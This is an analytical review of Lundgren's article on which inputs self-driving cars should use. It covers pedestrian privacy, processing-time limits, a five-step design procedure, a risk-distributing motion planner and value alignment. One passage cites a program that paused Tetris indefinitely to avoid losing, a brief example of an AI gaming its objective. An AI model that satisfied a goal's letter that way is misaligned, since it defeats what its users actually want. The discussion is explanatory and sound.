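Passengers can refuse to ride in a self-driving car, but pedestrians cannot choose whether one records them. In his 2025 article, Lundgren rejects the view that a car may never record people without their consent, because that rule would make driving impossible. Human drivers also look at pedestrians without their consent, and have a duty to look. Lundgren suggests that a machine that encrypts and deletes its recordings might protect people's privacy better than a human driver.

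He therefore treats the recording as a risk and applies Hansson's condition that exposure to risk must be part of an equitable system that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians benefit from road transport, if only because it delivers the goods they buy, so a car may record them for safety. Lundgren finds no comparable benefit to them if a company sells the footage or a state uses it for mass surveillance. He concludes that companies should follow a *maximal data protection policy*, under which they may collect and use data only for safety or other ethically required purposes. He argues that making the data open to everyone would not help, because people with money and technical skill would still gain the most from it and could most easily avoid being watched.

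Lundgren applies the same policy to passengers, even those who would gladly sell their data. Their data help build models that reveal facts about other people, as the Facebook volunteers' data did, and nobody can consent on another person's behalf. This part of the argument is weaker, because a medical survey also reveals statistical facts about people who took no part in it, and few of us would forbid patients to join one. Lundgren adds that separately harmless pieces of information can become dangerous when combined. That is a good reason to limit how much data companies collect, but it does not clearly justify a ban on all commercial use.

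The policy would not solve the input-selection problem either. Lundgren assumes that cars need some data for safety and deliberately leaves open how much. He also allows limited use of recordings in criminal investigations, as with other surveillance systems.

A burglary in San Francisco in January 2026 shows how much can depend on what a company does with its recordings. A man stole clothes from a yoga studio and left in a driverless taxi run by Waymo, whose latest cars have 29 cameras. Police obtained a warrant for the account details and the video, but by the time they filed it in April, Waymo no longer had the interior footage and had blurred the faces in the exterior footage. According to TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026), police had made no arrest nearly six months after the theft. Waymo says it does not use facial recognition.

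This supports the best objection to Lundgren on privacy. A car must detect people in the road but rarely has to identify them, so its makers can often add a camera and limit the harm by blurring or deleting the footage. The harm to privacy then depends more on how the company stores and uses the data than on the choice of input.

But the people in the footage have to trust the company to do this, and Waymo has not disclosed how long it keeps video. A company may also want to keep recordings to train its software. *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026), a study based on interviews with drivers, links machine learning's need for data to a pressure for comprehensive surveillance that goes beyond any one manufacturer's choices. The OECD's *Data in an evolving technological landscape* (2022) describes a growing range of actors who collect, process and store data from connected and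 automated vehicles, much of it probably personal.

Companies can also contact the police on their own initiative. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that Waymo disabled a taxi in San Mateo, California, and alerted the police to two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from it. Police said that Waymo's systems had detected the behaviour. Stopping the car may well have been reasonable, but the case shows how easily monitoring for safety becomes monitoring for the police. Lundgren deliberately leaves the precise limits of safety open, but a policy that permits data use "for safety" needs a clearer definition.

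### Time

A machine also needs time to process its inputs. Lundgren argues that a machine that would make better decisions if it could finish its analysis may make worse ones when it has to act quickly.

Suppose a car has 0.5 seconds to decide whether to brake, and must brake if the risk of a collision exceeds 1%. With a small set of inputs, it finishes in 0.3 seconds, estimates the risk at 2% and brakes. With a larger set, it needs 0.8 seconds. At the deadline it has processed mostly data that suggest a low risk, so it estimates the risk at 0.5% and wrongly drives on. If it had finished, it would have estimated the risk at 1.8% and braked. It can't wait for the result, because at 50 km/h it would travel another 4.2 metres in the extra 0.3 seconds.

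A car that maximises expected utility instead of following a fixed rule about risk can make the same mistake, because an unfinished analysis can also give it the wrong probabilities. In the earlier example of a pedestrian at a crossing, braking had the higher expected utility whenever the chance that she would step out was above 1%, so a premature estimate of 0.5% would lead this car to drive on too.

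Lundgren acknowledges that the extra inputs were unnecessary here, because the car decided correctly without them. But they might be essential in another situation. Using the small set, the car might estimate the risk at 0.9%, when the larger set and enough time would have led it to estimate 1.5%. If designers knew in advance how much time and precision every situation called for, they could treat the choice of inputs as an optimisation problem. They don't know this for a car that has to drive in many different conditions.

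Faster processors help, but some problems grow faster than processors improve. A program that checks every combination of ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 cases, and with twenty facts it has more than a million. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, analysed problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics and found that solving most of them exactly can take too much computation. A moral machine may therefore have to use an answer it can compute efficiently instead of the best one. Real cars already rely on approximations and would not check every combination, so each new sensor need not double the delay. A car can also process several inputs at once, in which case an extra one may add no delay.

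A more direct reply is that the car does not have to choose between the two sets. It could use an *anytime algorithm*, which produces a rough answer quickly and improves it for as long as time remains. The car could process the small set first, start braking after 0.3 seconds and use the remaining 0.2 seconds to check its estimate. This would prevent the mistake, provided that the car did not replace its finished estimate of 2% with the unfinished one of 0.5%. Lundgren's example is therefore a problem for machines that have to process everything before they can act sensibly, not for every machine with more inputs.

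The designers would still have to decide which inputs the car should process first and how reliable a rough estimate must be before the car acts on it. Uber made a version of this choice when it had its test car wait one second before emergency braking, for fear of false alarms. The car should also have better evidence before it swerves than before it brakes, because it can release the brakes a moment later if the danger turns out to be small, but it may be unable to undo a swerve.

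## Lundgren's five-step procedure and the paper's reception

If a machine's inputs are part of what ethicists have to judge, they need some way of judging them. Near the end of his article, Lundgren sketches a procedure with five steps:

1. Settle the basic goals of the machine's decisions.
2. Find out which technical options exist for achieving them.
3. Identify the ethical costs of each option, such as a loss of privacy or transparency.
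4. Decide how much certainty would justify those costs, and whether another option would have lower ones.
5. Consider how time limits affect all of this.

Lundgren suggests treating time limits as part of identifying and weighing the costs, and he expects ethicists to go back and forth between the steps. They could try to write out every condition in advance, but he also offers an easier way, which is to compare the available designs. They would first ask whether each design's benefits seem to outweigh its risks, including abuse and accidental misuse, and then compare the designs that pass with one another.

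### Three designs for a car

Suppose a manufacturer is choosing between three designs. The first detects only the position, speed and type of each object. The second also estimates pedestrians' ages from camera images. The third also identifies pedestrians by their faces and looks up their ages in a database.

The best design depends on the goal. The German ethics commission would reject the goal of ranking people by age in an unavoidable crash, so a car would have no reason to use age that way. But a car that aims to avoid hitting anyone could use age to help predict who might run into the road, because children are more likely to do so.

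The rest of the procedure might go as follows, using invented numbers. One pedestrian in ten is a child. A child has a 2% chance of stepping out, and an adult 0.2%. Slowing down causes 1 unit of harm through delay and prevents 200 units if the pedestrian steps out. Slowing for a child therefore gains $0.02 \times 200 - 1 = 3$ units on average, while slowing for an adult loses 0.6. A car that cannot tell children from adults would lose an average of 0.24 units per pedestrian by slowing for everyone, so on these numbers it should slow for no one.

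When we look for technical options, we may find one that wasn't on the original list. A car with a lidar can measure how tall a pedestrian is without recording a face, and height is a fairly good clue to whether someone is a child. With some assumed error rates, the four designs compare as follows:

| What the car uses | Children recognised | Adults mistaken for children | Average gain per pedestrian |
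|---|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and type | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Height as well | 80% | 5% | 0.213 |
| Estimated age as well | 90% | 10% | 0.216 |
| Identity and recorded age as well | 100% | 0% | 0.300 |

Identifying faces gives the largest gain, but it would bring the mass surveillance described in the grandma problem. Lundgren suggests we may well conclude that facial recognition is too risky, and that we should then consider options that leave the car less certain. Estimating age from images is less intrusive, but here it adds only 0.003 to what the car gains from height. Even a small loss of privacy could outweigh that improvement.

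Time limits also count against identifying faces. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so a match that takes a second may come too late, and the car would need another way to decide in the meantime. The car can measure height from further away and without a database. On these numbers, measuring height is the best design, although nobody had proposed it at the start.

### What the procedure leaves open

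The calculation needed weights for delay and injury, and the final choice also needed one for privacy. Lundgren's procedure supplies none of them. He asks how ethically important it is to know that a probability lies between 0.99 and 1 rather than between 0.8 and 1, but doesn't answer. Two people could follow all five steps, agree on every fact about the sensors and still choose different cars.

Lundgren also does not say who should decide. A manufacturer may care most about its passengers, who are its customers, whereas pedestrians bear much of the risk and most of the surveillance. A regulator could represent both groups but would depend on the manufacturer for much of its information about what the sensors can do.

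Lundgren's test for whether a design is permissible has the same weakness as ordinary expected utility, since a large gain to passengers could justify a serious burden on pedestrians who cannot opt out. He allows for values that do not reduce to consequences, so he could add a condition that protects these pedestrians, but the five steps do not include one.

The procedure also needs some prior view of which facts matter. We looked for ways to recognise children because we already believed that children behave differently near roads. If nobody had thought of this, no comparison of sensors would have revealed the omission. Repeating the steps after a crash may help designers find a missing fact, but the crash may already have hurt someone.

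Lundgren presents the procedure only as a sketch, and it has some use despite these gaps. It would have led a manufacturer to consider height before building a database of faces. But it is closer to a checklist than to a method for reaching an answer.

### Did earlier work consider only the goals?

Lundgren claims that the ethical analysis of machine decisions currently "focuses only on the first step", which concerns goals. Elsewhere in the same section he says more carefully that ethicists largely neglect inputs, at least in the literature on self-driving cars. The careful version is easier to defend. Davnall had already considered in 2019 what a car could find out about pedestrians and how gathering that information would burden them. Lundgren also mentions in his footnotes a substantial 2012 discussion of privacy in self-driving cars by the legal scholar Dorothy Glancy.

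Another counterexample comes from Heather Roff's *The folly of trolleys* (2018), a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Roff argues that ethicists should start from how the cars work. She expects the cars to use a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions without seeing the whole situation. The car assigns probabilities to possible states of the world, together called its belief, and updates them after each action and observation. It chooses actions for their expected reward over time, so an action that looks best now may be a poor choice overall.

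Roff discusses technical limits in some detail. Sensors have limited range and accuracy, objects hide other objects, and the scene has changed by the time the car has processed its readings. Finding the best policy can also take too much computation, so engineers use approximations and lose the guarantee that the car will act optimally. An engineer also has to decide how to trade off objectives that may conflict, such as saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable. She includes privacy among the values at stake and asks about surveillance in shared cars.

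Her paper therefore covers technical options, time limits and some ethical costs, nearly three years before Lundgren's article. But she mostly takes the sensors' limits as given. She doesn't ask which sensors the car should have, or compare the harm done by an extra one with the certainty it adds, a comparison that is Lundgren's main contribution.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness had come closer to making Lundgren's point, though not for cars. *Fair Inputs and Fair Outputs* (2020) considers which questions a system needs to ask to decide whether to offer someone a loan. An applicant's height seems irrelevant, for example. The paper proposes a "need-to-know" principle for inputs and argues that fairness in privacy can be incompatible with accuracy. It also observes that fairness researchers had studied inputs less than outputs, which gives Lundgren some support.

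### A planner that distributes risk

Engineers have since built software that shows how far the procedure can be put into practice. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner developed at the Technical University of Munich. It generates many possible paths for a car and estimates the risk that each path creates for each road user. If any paths fall within a maximum acceptable risk, it picks the one among them that scores best on risk, travel time and comfort combined. Otherwise, it considers only risk.

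The planner defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. It derives the collision probabilities from a neural network's predictions of where other road users will go. The harm estimate depends on the type of road user, the angle and area of impact, and the sudden change in each road user's velocity. The planner calculates each road user's change by multiplying their relative speed by the other's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by $50 \times 1500/1575$, or about 48 km/h, and the car's by about 2 km/h. The planner converts such figures into a harm score between 0 and 1, using a model fitted to American crash data. By design, it does not use age, gender or quality of life.

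The planner combines several principles to distribute risk. It is designed to reduce the average risk, the differences in risk between people, and the greatest possible harm to anyone. It can also give less weight to risks for road users who are responsible for them. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 0.05 and a passenger 0.01, while another gives each of them 0.035. The unequal path has the lower average, 0.03 against 0.035. But if the planner adds the difference between the two risks with equal weight, the unequal path scores 0.07 and the equal path 0.035, so the choice depends on the weight given to equality.

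Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They weighted the principles equally and left out responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk than the selfish one did, while the risk to the car itself was similar.

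This result is partly built in, because the ethical planner minimises the same kind of estimated risk that the researchers used to judge it. The crashes in the simulations are a better test, and in them the two planners did a similar amount of harm to other road users overall. The researchers attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The ethical planner distributed estimated risk as they intended, but the evidence that it would prevent injuries is weaker.

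In Lundgren's terms, the project covers the goals, the technical limits and the need to decide quickly, but it treats the car's sensors as given and does not compare the benefits of different inputs with their drawbacks. The researchers leave the final values of the weights to a future social consensus, which confirms that weights are a separate problem.

Maximilian Geisslinger made a first attempt to find such weights in his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). He asked volunteers nine questions, each with two ways of distributing risk, and averaged the weights implied by their answers. Most people gave little weight to equality, but they disagreed about whether to reduce the overall risk or the greatest possible harm. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and he points out that an average is a compromise rather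 than a consensus. He suggests asking people next time whether they could accept a given setting, even if they would not have chosen it.

The thesis also gives a more realistic example of a missing fact than the grandmother case. A car detects another vehicle moving dangerously and classifies that vehicle's driver as responsible, but the driver was reacting properly to a third vehicle outside the range of the car's sensors. A planner that gives less weight to risks faced by people responsible for the danger would then treat the driver unfairly, even if its principle of responsibility were correct. Geisslinger acknowledges that a car may also detect members of some groups less reliably. Leaving age and gender out of the planner does not correct for this.

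### Good values and missing facts

Lundgren does not refer by name to *value alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. But his argument, if applied to this problem, implies that a correct statement of values is not enough. A system must also be able to observe the facts those values refer to, or at least find good evidence for them.

Computer scientists have made a parallel point about systems that plan a series of actions. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, describe a power plant that must sometimes cut off a neighbourhood because demand exceeds supply. The plant's model of the world includes the price of power, each neighbourhood's demand and whether the plant is meeting it. A policy is a function from states of this model to actions, $\pi: S \to A$, so it must prescribe the same action for any two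 situations that the model describes the same way.

Suppose, to extend the example, that two neighbourhoods have the same demand, but several people in one of them depend on ventilators at home. The plant's operators want to protect these people, so they tell the system never to cut off anyone whose life depends on electricity. If the model does not include ventilators, the system cannot apply the rule. Nashed and colleagues write that actions roughly equivalent for the task may have drastically different ethical implications.

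Adding the missing fact makes the problem harder to solve, because one yes-or-no fact about each of 30 neighbourhoods would multiply the number of possible states by about a billion. Designers therefore have to leave a lot out. Nashed and colleagues call choosing what to include a "dark art" that researchers rarely discuss, and say that papers often list the relevant variables without justifying them. They also say that inputs have historically caused more controversy in research on fairness than in research on ethical decision-making, which supports Lundgren's complaint about his own field.

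The model can also include a fact that the system can't observe. If the system can't tell from electricity meters who needs a ventilator, it has only a prior probability, like the car's 0.3 chance that an adult is a grandmother. This is still better than leaving the fact out, because the system can use that probability to be cautious, for example by warning a neighbourhood before cutting off its power.

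A capable system could find the missing information itself, for example by asking residents whether they need electricity for medical reasons or by searching hospital records. That may solve the practical problem, but it brings back the ethical one, because someone has to decide which records the system may search. Designers need rules about what a system may gather, especially when it can gather information freely.

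Lundgren's example of the program that paused Tetris to avoid losing illustrates a different problem. The program had all the information it needed about the game, but its goal left out something people would normally take for granted, namely that it should keep playing. A better goal would have fixed the program, whereas the power plant already has a good rule and needs a better source of information.

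### Citations and responses

The article has attracted little discussion, and no philosopher appears to have published a reply to it. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists three works that cite it, though such lists are often incomplete. One is Lundgren's own article on safety requirements, which came out in April 2020, more than a year before the *Synthese* article, so it can't be a response to the published version. Another is *On the need for a global AI ethics* (2024), which Lundgren wrote with five colleagues and which is about how the effects of AI vary around the world.

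The only outside author on the list is Avigail Ferdman, who published *Bowling alone in the autonomous vehicle* in 2022. Ferdman shares Lundgren's view that ethicists have focused too much on crashes, but examines how driverless cars may affect human well-being rather than what information the cars should have.

More direct criticism comes from two unsigned reading notes, apparently from Utrecht University, which engage with the argument but carry much less weight than published articles. *Lundgren2021MachineDecisions-A* accepts that uncertainty belongs in the moral evaluation but doubts that ethicists can apply the rest. Companies often keep their models secret, and complex models are hard to understand, so outsiders may not know what a machine can do with its inputs. The note also argues that technology changes too fast for anyone to fix the amount of input a machine needs. The secrecy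 objection is serious, because ethicists cannot compare options that companies will not describe. The objection about change is weaker, since Lundgren tells ethicists to revisit the steps and does not ask for a fixed amount of input.

*Lundgren2021MachineDecisions-B* objects that Lundgren criticises current practice without offering a comprehensive alternative. The note quotes the passage straight after his five steps but does not discuss the steps. The objection is still partly right, because the steps list what ethicists should consider but leave the hardest judgements to them.

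The Munich planner is not a response to the article either. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the overview of self-driving cars that Lundgren wrote with Hansson and Belin, but not his article on inputs. They seem to have arrived at similar questions independently, by trying to build a planner that could run in a car with limited information.
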